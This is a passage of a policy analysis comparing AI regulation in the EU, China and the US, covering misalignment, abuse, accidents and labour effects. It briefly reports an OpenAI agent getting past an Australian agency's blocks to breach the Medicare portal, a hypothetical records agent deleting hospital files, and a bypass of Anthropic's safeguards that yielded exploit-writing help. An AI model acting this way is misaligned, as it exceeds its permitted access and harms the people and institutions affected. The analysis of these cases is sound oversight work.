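A stands for agency, which depends on having work, adequate pay and useful time. W stands for wellbeing, which is based on time for family and rest. E stands for economic stability, which combines income, inequality and employment. Because the scores are multiplied together, a zero in any of them makes the total zero.

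The result depends heavily on α + β, the share of the hours freed by automation that people gain for family (α) and rest (β). In a case modelled on the United States, where the share is 0.10, any automation lowers the total. With a share of 0.70, modelled on Canada, the best level of automation is about 20 hours of each person's working week. Kandasamy gives a formula for the minimum share at which automation starts to help:

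(α + β)* = 1 − φ(1 − G) / (κδ + φ(1 − G))

Here φ is the productivity gain, G is inequality on a scale from 0 to 1, κ is how strongly automation raises inequality, and δ is how much of the gain goes to capital owners. The US values (φ = 0.066, G = 0.41, κ = 0.02, δ = 0.6) give a minimum of about 0.24.

That threshold is not reliable enough to put in a law. Kandasamy leaves wellbeing out of the formula because the wellbeing score always starts at 1, but the threshold depends on how fast that score rises as people gain free time. Differentiating the whole product with the same values, and splitting the time equally between family and rest, gives about 0.20. The simulations use different values for some inputs and give a threshold near 0.42. The meaning of α + β also changes, from workers' free time to government spending on retraining and income support. A country can spend a lot on retraining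 without giving workers more free time.

Kandasamy has tested the measure only in simulations. One set of simulated agents followed the formulas and, as expected, ended up close to the predicted best level of automation. Another set learned by trial and error to raise the score. In the American case, these agents pushed automation to between 30 and 40 hours a week, which gave people plenty of free time, but wages fell below a living wage. Kandasamy concludes that governments would have to enforce the minimum for redistribution separately from the total score. Combining safety and distribution in one number carries a similar risk, because a good score on one could hide a bad score on the other.

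Nobody has checked the threshold against the history of a real economy. Kandasamy acknowledges that the model does not distinguish between types of job or account for AI tools that make workers more capable. The threshold would also be hard to apply to a company, which controls its own use of automation but not the national total.

### Triggers for robots

Liu's proposal is narrower and more practical. It concerns embodied AI, meaning AI in robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Liu accepts that robots may displace workers, but considers the greater danger to be that governments will notice too late, respond too slowly and deliver help only after the damage has spread. The proposal has four parts:

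1. Large users of robots report regularly on which tasks the machines do and how workers' hours and pay change.
2. Each company in the supply chain, from the model's developer to the warehouse that uses the robot, is responsible for what it controls.
3. A change beyond a set limit triggers a review, which can lead to notice for workers, retraining partly at the firm's expense, or a competition inquiry.
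4. Funds that employers help to finance pay automatically for wage insurance and other support.

In Liu's warehouse example, a review starts if robots' operating hours rise by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fall by more than 10%. A rise in robot hours from 10,000 to 12,500 (25%) and a fall in workers' hours from 4,000 to 3,500 (12.5%) would start a review. But if robot hours rose by 15% and workers' hours fell by 30%, the rule would not start one, although the workers would be worse off than in the first case.

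Liu calls the limits "illustrative rather than empirically validated" and wants pilot projects to test them. There is little data yet on robots that run on general AI models, and recent employment studies mostly cover software. Companies might also reclassify tasks to stay below a limit, so Liu proposes outside verification. Even accurate reports would not show whether robots caused the lost hours, though a review could investigate that.

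Reporting on tasks is the most promising part of Liu's proposal. Employment statistics show whether people have jobs but not what they do in them, and in Denmark work changed well before earnings or hours did. Liu would also keep the existing safety, labour and competition rules and connect them through shared data, much as a modular framework would.

If the hospital had to file such a report for its records agent, before any attack the report would show that the agent had taken over the clerks' work and that the hours spent checking records had fallen to zero. The labour ministry could use it to arrange wage insurance, and the safety regulator could ask who was now checking the agent, without either needing authority over the other.

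## What a broad statute covers in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act applies in hospitals, banks, schools and factories across 27 countries. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, calls it the first comprehensive legal framework on AI in the world. It is therefore the best available test of whether one statute can govern different kinds of risk. So far it has done so mainly by dividing them among four sets of rules, which are based on different ideas of what makes AI dangerous.

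### Four sets of rules

Article 5 bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. Most of these bans protect fundamental rights, and a more accurate system would not make the practice acceptable.

The high-risk rules allow a system on the market if its provider, usually the developer, takes precautions. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as a surgical robot, or because it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as scoring exams, judging creditworthiness or sorting job applications. Articles 9 to 15 require the provider to manage risks, check the training data, keep records, allow for human oversight, and make the system accurate and secure. The method comes from EU product safety law. The provider assesses the system before selling it, and regulators presume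 that the system complies if it follows an official "harmonised standard".

Article 50 requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, and that providers mark synthetic images, audio, video and text so that software can detect them.

The last set of duties concerns general-purpose models, whatever their use. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists every provider's duties as keeping technical documentation, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training content. Providers have further duties if a model's high-impact capabilities give it "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk. Article 55 requires the provider to test the model, including with simulated attacks,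 reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

| Rules | What brings a system or model under them | Underlying idea | Usual enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans (Article 5) | A forbidden practice | Fundamental rights | National authorities |
| High-risk, products (Annex I) | A role in a regulated product's safety | Product safety | National product regulators |
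| High-risk, uses (Annex III) | A sensitive use | Fundamental rights, with product safety methods | National authorities |
| Transparency (Article 50) | Contact with people, or synthetic content | Protection from deception | National authorities |
| General-purpose models (Articles 51 to 56) | Generality, then capability | Model capability | The Commission's AI Office |

The third row is the most awkward combination. An engineer can test whether a brake stops a car within a set distance, but a test of whether software sorts job applications fairly depends on the fairness metric.

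The division between enforcers is also more complicated than the table shows. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and gave the AI Office sole charge of most systems whose provider also made the underlying model. The Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions apply to regulated products, critical infrastructure, the courts, and systems provided by police, border authorities and banks. If a national authority suspects a breach by a company the Office supervises, it can ask the Office to look into it, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

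### What the Act does about each risk

**Misalignment** falls mainly under Article 55. The Act does not use the word, but the code of practice lists loss of control among the systemic risks that signatories must assess. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and that oversight may catch a misaligned system whatever the cause of its behaviour.

The biggest gap in the Act's coverage is before release. Article 55 covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. But Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service, except for testing in real-world conditions. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of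 the Act, shows that the 2026 amendments did not change this exclusion. An agent that a company uses for its own work in the Union can count as in service, but an experimental agent that a developer runs in California probably does not, even if it breaks into a European server.

The Act's definition of a "serious incident" might also exclude such a break-in. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. An intrusion like the one at Australia's Medicare portal, where OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen personal information, might not fall into any of these categories.

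The rules on **adversarial abuse** are spread across more of the Act. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attacks, and Article 55 covers the risk that a frontier model might help someone plan a cyberattack or build a weapon. The newest ban covers AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and it applies to both providers and users. A provider breaks it by selling a system meant for this purpose, or one that can easily be used for it and lacks reasonable safeguards.

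However, the ban on use applies only to "deployers", which the Act defines to exclude people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The case of a teenager who makes such an image of a classmate at home is therefore left to criminal law, as are most fraud and theft. The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

**Accidents** get the most detailed treatment, but only for high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council say the high-risk rules address bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents.

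The hospital's records agent would probably not count as high-risk. Annex III does not list managing patient files, and software that only stores and sorts records is not normally a medical device. The same agent would be high-risk if it decided which emergency patients to treat first. Because different companies made the model and the agent, the AI Office would supervise the frontier developer's model and a national authority would supervise the software company's agent. Neither could use the high-risk rules to make the hospital limit what the agent may delete. Data protection law might do more to limit deletions, because it requires the hospital to keep patients' data secure.

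The Act covers **labour effects** only where AI makes or informs decisions about people at work. Annex III lists systems for recruitment, promotion, dismissal, task allocation and performance monitoring. Once these rules apply, employers will have to tell workers before using such a system on them.

Suppose a company buys software that ranks job applicants. The AI Act gives regulators a way to intervene if the software marks down older applicants. But if the software works perfectly and the company dismisses six of its eight recruiters, no rule in the Act applies to the dismissals, which remain a matter for labour and social law. Article 2(11) lets the EU and its member states keep or pass laws that protect workers better when employers use AI, but it doesn't require them to do so.

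### The missing liability law

The Act mostly works through duties and fines and does not give victims a general right to compensation. In September 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did unless the defendant proved otherwise. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

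A revised Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap. It treats software as a product, and a victim has to prove that the product was defective but not that anyone was careless. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient injured by the hospital's agent might be able to claim against the software company under these rules. The hospital could not claim under them for its lost records, because they protect only individuals and exclude data used for professional purposes. Claims about careless deployment still depend on 27 national systems of law, so even the most comprehensive AI regime in the world has fragmented rules on who pays for much of the harm.

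### How the Act changed

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by use and had no chapter on general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The member states' governments agreed their position six days later, and the Parliament confirmed its own in June 2023, according to the Council of the EU's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement*. A law based on intended uses barely addressed a product that could write a poem, a contract or a computer virus. Legislators therefore added a chapter based on what models can do, so the final Act assesses risk by both use and capability.

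The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its rules due to apply in stages. The Omnibus changed this timetable when it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for sensitive uses were due to apply. The table combines the official text with the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Rules | Date in the 2024 Act | Position in early December 2026 |
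|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | In force |
| Ban on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | None | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| Transparency | 2 August 2026 | In force; older generators of synthetic content had until 2 December to add marking |
| National test sites ("sandboxes") | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 August 2027 |
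| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The part of the Act that deals most directly with accidents and unfair treatment at work does not yet apply. A provider that has sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the requirements take effect can keep selling the same design without meeting them until it makes a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but a private recruitment firm could still be using an exempt design in 2035.

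The Omnibus also changed what the Act requires. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, but must take measures to support their learning. AI in machinery has moved out of the Act's main high-risk regime and into machinery law, which the Commission must update by August 2028 to give the same level of protection. For other regulated products, the Commission has until August 2027 to decide which of the Act's duties it can limit because the product's own law already protects people equally well.

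### Why the high-risk rules are late

The best-documented reason is missing standards. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to produce standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. The official text of the Omnibus states that these delays, along with the slow creation of national authorities and assessment procedures, made compliance more expensive than expected.

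Missing standards can't be the whole explanation, though, because general-purpose models have none either. The Commission had not requested any by October 2026, yet the duties for those models began on time, with the code of practice as a guide. This may be because few companies make such models, so one office can deal with them directly, while the high-risk rules apply to far more companies, in fields with little in common.

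That is the main evidence for breadth as a cause. A standards committee has to write requirements that make sense for an exam marker, a credit score and a lift. Many of these products also have their own safety laws, and legislators moved machinery out of the main regime, which shows that they found at least one of these overlaps hard to manage. But the range of sectors in the high-risk rules caused more trouble than the combination of different risks in one statute, since the bans and the rules for general-purpose models went ahead while the high-risk rules were delayed.

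Politics also mattered, as the European Commission proposed the Omnibus as part of a programme to strengthen competitiveness and lighten regulation. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, by the public policy scholar Philip Haynes, also links the changes to a growing debate about how to balance innovation, business and public protection. In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the high-risk rules start once standards and other support were ready, with a final deadline. The Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, so the rules are now due in December 2027 whether or not the standards exist.

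If missing standards had been the only problem, legislators could have changed only the dates, but they also weakened the duty on staff training. That change is unrelated to standards, and the official justification is the burden on companies, especially small ones. Most likely, the statute's breadth made the standards hard to write, their absence made the original date hard to defend, and politics determined how much else changed at the same time.

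Some critics think the amendments changed too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls them "more cosmetic than real" and considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive. On this view, the extra months are of little use if companies then face nearly the same rules. But a company that can follow a finished standard in 2027 will be better off than one that had to guess how to comply in 2026, even if the duty is identical.

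### A definition without a map of the problems

*Pinning Down an Octopus* (Tomić and Štimac, 2025) makes the more basic criticism that the Act's definition of an AI system does not help officials identify what could go wrong. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Officials can use this definition to decide whether the Act applies, but it covers systems with very different risks, such as a spam filter and an agent that runs a company's accounts.

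Tomić and Štimac call the EU's definition of AI conceptual and want an operational one too, which would break the subject into parts that regulators can inspect. They propose three parts that would remain even as the technology changed: the model that makes decisions, the data, and the interface through which people use the system. Within these parts, they identify nine issues for regulators, and they argue that a clear list of issues would also help authorities divide the work. They also argue that the EU tends to produce abstract definitions because so many governments and interest groups have to agree.

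They also worry that the Act neglects systems outside the high-risk class. Biased data can cause harm in ordinary consumer products, but the Act's detailed data rules apply only to high-risk systems.

The criticism is too strong for the high-risk rules, because Articles 9 to 15 divide the problem into data, records, oversight, accuracy and security. It applies better to AI agents. The Omnibus added a list of technology types so that authorities can specify which systems each assessment body is qualified to check. The list places "agentic AI" under other emerging technologies not covered by any other code, even though agents caused some of the most serious incidents of 2026. Even a good operational definition would not bring job losses into the Act, because a system with a sound model, good data and a clear interface can still cause them.

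### China's separate rules

China has regulated AI one issue at a time. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, on "deep synthesis" (which includes deepfakes) in January 2023, on public generative AI services in August 2023, and on labelling AI-generated content in September 2025. Draft rules on humanlike AI companions followed that December. A general AI law appeared in the government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not in the one for 2025.

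China's issue-by-issue approach has been faster. Its binding rules on generative AI took effect less than nine months after the release of ChatGPT and about four months after the public draft. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began 32 months after ChatGPT's release. Regulating issue by issue is only part of the reason. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which leads on most of these rules, can issue them with other ministries and without a parliamentary vote. The generative AI rules also serve political control, since they require content to reflect "core socialist values".

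The drawback is that the rules overlap. A company that offers a chatbot to the public may have to register its algorithm under the 2022 rules, meet the deepfake rules of January 2023, pass a security assessment under the generative AI rules and follow the 2025 rules on labels. "Deep synthesis" and "generative AI" cover much of the same technology, and regulators have regulated labelling several times. A single lead agency presumably limits the contradictions.

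China's separate rules do not cover the four risks more widely than the EU's single statute does. The 2022 rules protect workers whose tasks an algorithm assigns, such as delivery riders, but don't deal with riders who lose their jobs to robots. The generative AI rules exempt companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, which leaves much the same gap before release as the EU's Article 2(8). A national safety framework, updated in September 2025, discusses loss of control but is not binding.

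The EU can also move fairly quickly on a narrow subject. Legislators added the ban on sexual deepfakes to the Commission's November 2025 proposal during negotiations. The ban applied from 2 December 2026, a year before the first of the postponed high-risk rules.

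## What divided rules cover in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on frontier models. Rules came instead from state legislatures, federal agencies using older powers, and general laws on subjects such as banking and fraud. The country is therefore a reasonable test of what separate lawmakers cover without an overall plan.

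### Three state laws with shared definitions

California enacted its frontier law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and the legislature later amended it to match California's law more closely. Illinois followed in July 2026.

The three laws define a frontier model in nearly the same words, as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company that trains such models and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

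The laws deal with "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
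- evade the control of its developer or user

Large developers have to publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit these risks, and a report on each new model. They also have to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of the models. These summaries give the states some information about what happens inside a company before release, a stage that the EU's Act mostly leaves out.

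The table compares the laws, using the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
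| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

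In all three states, a developer has only 24 hours to alert the authorities if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The fines are small for companies of this size. Even for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

### Incidents the state laws would miss

A developer has to report only a "critical safety incident", which is narrowly defined. Unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. The only other reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

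California's 15-day deadline would probably not have applied to the Medicare breach of June 2026, because OpenAI's agent injured nobody, caused far less than $1 billion in damage, and, as far as is known, did not deceive OpenAI when it got past an Australian agency's blocks. OpenAI wrote to Australia 29 days after it discovered the breach.

The laws count a cyberattack or theft only if a model acts with no meaningful human oversight. A theft by a hacker who directs a frontier model as a skilled assistant is outside the definition, regardless of the amount. The $6.34 billion theft from Binance in October 2026 was far above the laws' $1 billion threshold, but it did not qualify because people directed it.

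The state laws cover the most extreme forms of misalignment, weapons-related abuse, and rare catastrophic accidents, but not labour effects. The hypothetical hospital would have no duties under them, and its deleted records would fall far below the reporting threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that no state law yet covers as many models, risks or kinds of harm as the EU's rules.

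### Who checks the developers

California and New York let large developers decide whether to hire outside evaluators, but the developers must disclose the extent to which they used any. California's separate scheme for independent verifiers is also voluntary.

Illinois will require an audit every year from 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can read everything reasonably necessary, including passages the developer removed from its published documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

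The auditor judges whether the company has complied with the law, which mostly requires publishing a proper framework and following it. The auditor does not have to judge whether the model is safe, so, like management-based regulation, the audit is weak when a developer underestimates a danger.

### The cost of complying with three laws

Supporters of preemption say that differing state laws make companies repeat the same work. Lawyers disagree about how far this applies to frontier developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" of state AI laws, but *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) calls the three frontier laws "substantially harmonized" and says they have in effect created a national standard.

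The state laws on frontier AI overlap substantially. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports. A developer could write one framework, use 72 hours as its deadline for reporting incidents everywhere, and send much the same report to California, New York and Illinois. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center says many frontier developers are likely to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared model as the basis for a national standard, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism".

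The remaining duplication is mostly administrative. Large developers must file a statement about their ownership and contacts every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. Each state also charges developers for the cost of administering its law.

The Illinois audit will probably cost more than the paperwork, but a single federal law with the same audit would cost a developer about as much. The added cost comes from the stricter rule, not from having three laws. The statutes list the work a company has to do but not its cost, and nobody will be able to measure the full cost until the audits begin in 2028.

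Many state laws on other uses of AI, by contrast, also apply to small companies that cannot afford a large legal department. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* looked at state AI laws from 2023 to 2025 and found a growing consensus even in this area. But states that agree on what they want from AI companies can still require different forms by different dates.

The frontier laws could also diverge. New York's new office can add reporting requirements by regulation. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. If California raised its threshold to 10²⁷ calculations and the other two states did not, some developers would have duties in New York and Illinois but not in California.

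Congress could remove much of the duplication without preempting the states. All three laws let a state accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, provided the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. In Illinois, the federal rule must also require independent audits. California and Illinois already use a form of preemption themselves by limiting what their own cities can do about frontier models.

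### What the states have learned from their differences

CSIS describes the states as test beds for policy. The clearest failure was California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have placed duties on companies that rent out computing power as well as on developers, and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the later bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York included the shutdown requirement. The bills that became law were modest and mostly required what the leading companies were already doing.

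The first version of New York's RAISE Act required audits, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then took it out. Illinois passed one a year later.

So far, the states have mainly learned which rules can pass. In early December 2026, only California's law was in force, and its first public summary of incidents was due in January 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. In Ostrom's account, governments copy policies that have succeeded elsewhere, but these states copied one another's definitions and duties before anyone could know whether they worked.

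### Export controls as a recall order

The three state laws do not let officials order a company to withdraw a dangerous model. When the federal government wanted to restrict two models in June 2026, it turned to export law, which governments mainly use to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign rivals. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out most of what happened:

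1. On 2 June, the president issued an order that set up voluntary cooperation between developers and the government on releasing frontier models.
2. An American company reportedly warned officials that researchers had found a way round the safeguards on Anthropic's models. Users could then get help with finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.
3. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order included foreign staff at Anthropic's offices in the United States.
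4. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.
5. On 26 June, the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the rule for Mythos 5.

The department ended the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic had added more safeguards by then, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

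The law was a poor fit for the order. As Mayer Brown explains, the department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had said that using software over the internet was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have it. One of the department's two legal grounds concerned military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet the order applied to foreigners from every country. One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, went to court to have the order cancelled.

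The order also restricted access by nationality, which had little to do with the danger. It barred a Canadian accountant from using the models but not an American criminal. It worked as a recall only because Anthropic could not determine its users' nationalities quickly enough. A company with better identity checks could have kept serving Americans, including any who knew how to bypass the safeguards.

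Secrecy was another problem, because other developers could not find out what standard Anthropic had failed to meet. The department sent the order as a private "is-informed" letter, which it often uses to tell chip companies that they need a licence to supply particular customers. Anthropic said that the weakness was minor and that other models shared it. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* quotes the company as saying that the same standard, applied to everyone, would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

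In the department's favor, it acted quickly, and Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave its security concern a factual basis. The extra safeguards may have been worth 18 days of disruption, although no public evidence shows that the order prevented an attack. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* argues that without broader safety rules, the department may have no options except private, one-off orders like this one. That is a better argument for a dedicated power to suspend a model, with a published standard and a right of appeal, than for a comprehensive law, because Congress could create that power in a short statute.

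### Three bills in Congress

Before the June order, federal oversight of frontier models relied on voluntary cooperation. CSIS reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release.

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law. The proposals differ mainly in how much they would add to those powers:

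- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties, and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

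The next table infers from these powers what each proposal could do about the four risks.

| Risk | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Evaluate models and block dangerous ones | Also refuse approval before release | Also observe development from inside, and make developers pay for harm |
| Adversarial abuse | Evaluate models and block dangerous ones | Also refuse approval before release | Also observe development from inside |
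| Accidents | Block a model if its faults make it dangerous | Also refuse approval before release | Also make developers pay for harm |
| Labour effects | No direct remedy | No direct remedy | No direct remedy, though a limit on capabilities might slow job losses |

Of the three, the SAFE AI Act deals best with cases like the Medicare breach. An evaluator inside OpenAI might have learned of the breach before the company wrote to Australia, and liability for unintended actions would not depend on whether anyone called the event misalignment or an accident. Approval before release would not have helped, because the agent was internal.

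Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in about July 2028, half a year after the first Illinois audits become due.

None of the proposals would override stronger state laws. A developer might therefore have to answer to a federal regulator as well as the three states, unless the states accepted its federal reports in place of separate state reports.

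### Counting documents by risk

To find out what American AI policy covers beyond a few prominent laws, the MIT AI Risk Initiative and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) classified about 1,000 documents by 24 kinds of risk. The documents came from CSET's AGORA archive, which collects laws, regulations, standards and similar documents on AI.

The researchers used a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, to read the documents. They chose it after a pilot study that compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, as CSET explains. The model gave each document a score for each risk: 1 if the document did not mention the risk, 2 if it mentioned the risk briefly, and 3 if it described specific measures in some detail.

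The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists the risks that the most and the fewest documents cover:

| Most covered | Least covered |
|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | The welfare and rights of AI systems |
| Failures of governance | Risks from several AI agents interacting |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort |
| Loss of privacy | Concentration of power |
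| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

The risks that the rules cover most are mainly ones regulators already knew from other technologies. The least covered risks include an effect on labour and the kind of failure that Srinivasan and colleagues found in teams of agents.

These rankings are only a rough guide. The researchers had checked the classifier against only six documents and had not finished a fuller validation study. The model also tended to mark a risk as covered wherever a document used the language of governance. This error would inflate "failures of governance" more than any other category, so that category's high rank may be partly an artefact. The archive consists mostly of American documents, and most of those are federal, so the ranking describes US federal governance better than governance worldwide and offers little information about the states.

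### Finance and the depth of coverage

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares federal documents with a survey of 272 experts. It covers the 684 federal documents in the archive whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The experts rated how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy were to each of the 24 risks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).

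Finance had the largest mismatch between vulnerability and attention. The experts gave finance and insurance a median vulnerability rating of 5 for 17 of the 24 risks, yet only 93 of the 684 documents mention the sector. Even among documents about fraud and scams, only 20% mention finance.

To measure the mismatch for one risk in one sector, Hung and colleagues use this formula:

gap = (v − 1)/4 − s

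Here v is the experts' rating and s is the share of documents on that risk that also mention the sector. With a rating of 5 and a share of 20%, the gap for fraud in finance is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If half the documents on fraud mentioned finance, the gap would still be 0.5. Few sectors could have a share close to 100%, so a high rating almost guarantees a large gap.

A sector's overall score is the square root of the average squared gap. Squaring removes the minus signs, so a sector with too much attention could score as badly as one with too little. Hung and colleagues rightly present the scores as a ranking of sectors, not as a measure of how much regulation is missing.

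The analysis also covered depth, the share of the documents mentioning a risk that describe detailed measures against it. Depth was below 50% for every risk and below a third for more than half of them. The table gives the figures for the categories closest to the four risks.

| Risk | Category in the study | Documents that mention it | Share of those with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones | 38 | 26% |
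| Adversarial abuse | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 43% |
| Adversarial abuse | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 39% |
| Accidents | Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 27% |
| Labour effects | Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 19% |
| Labour effects | Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0% |

Federal documents mention unreliable AI about seven times as often as misaligned AI. Labour effects rank lowest on both metrics, as they do in the state laws and the three federal proposals. Only nine documents mention risks from interacting agents, and only one describes detailed measures.

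### Why a count cannot show good governance

The number of documents about a risk shows how much attention lawmakers have paid to it, but not whether anyone is safer.

The 684 documents include bills that never became law, and each document counts the same. One is a section of a flood-warning law about a research fellowship at the National Weather Service. It lists AI as a possible research topic, and it counts as much as a major executive order. A risk could therefore rise in the ranking because many members of Congress had proposed minor bills about it.

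A detailed document can also have little effect, since it may describe a testing procedure without giving anyone the money or the power to carry it out. But the letter to Anthropic took two of the world's most capable models out of use within hours, and a private letter might never enter a public archive.

The archive's most serious limitation is that it typically leaves out general laws that apply to AI but don't mention it. Fraud is a crime whether or not the fraudster uses a cloned voice, and banks have to manage their risks whatever software they use. So finance may be better protected than its 93 documents suggest. Hung and colleagues make this point, but add that AI may create problems in finance and health care that general rules do not fully address, such as decisions that nobody can explain.

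If the hypothetical hospital were American, the most useful rules for its patient records might be the federal rules on health data, which a count of AI documents would miss. These rules are much older than today's AI agents and require hospitals to protect electronic records from improper alteration or destruction and to keep backups. A regulator could use them to ask why the agent had permission to delete any file, but they would not help the clerks.
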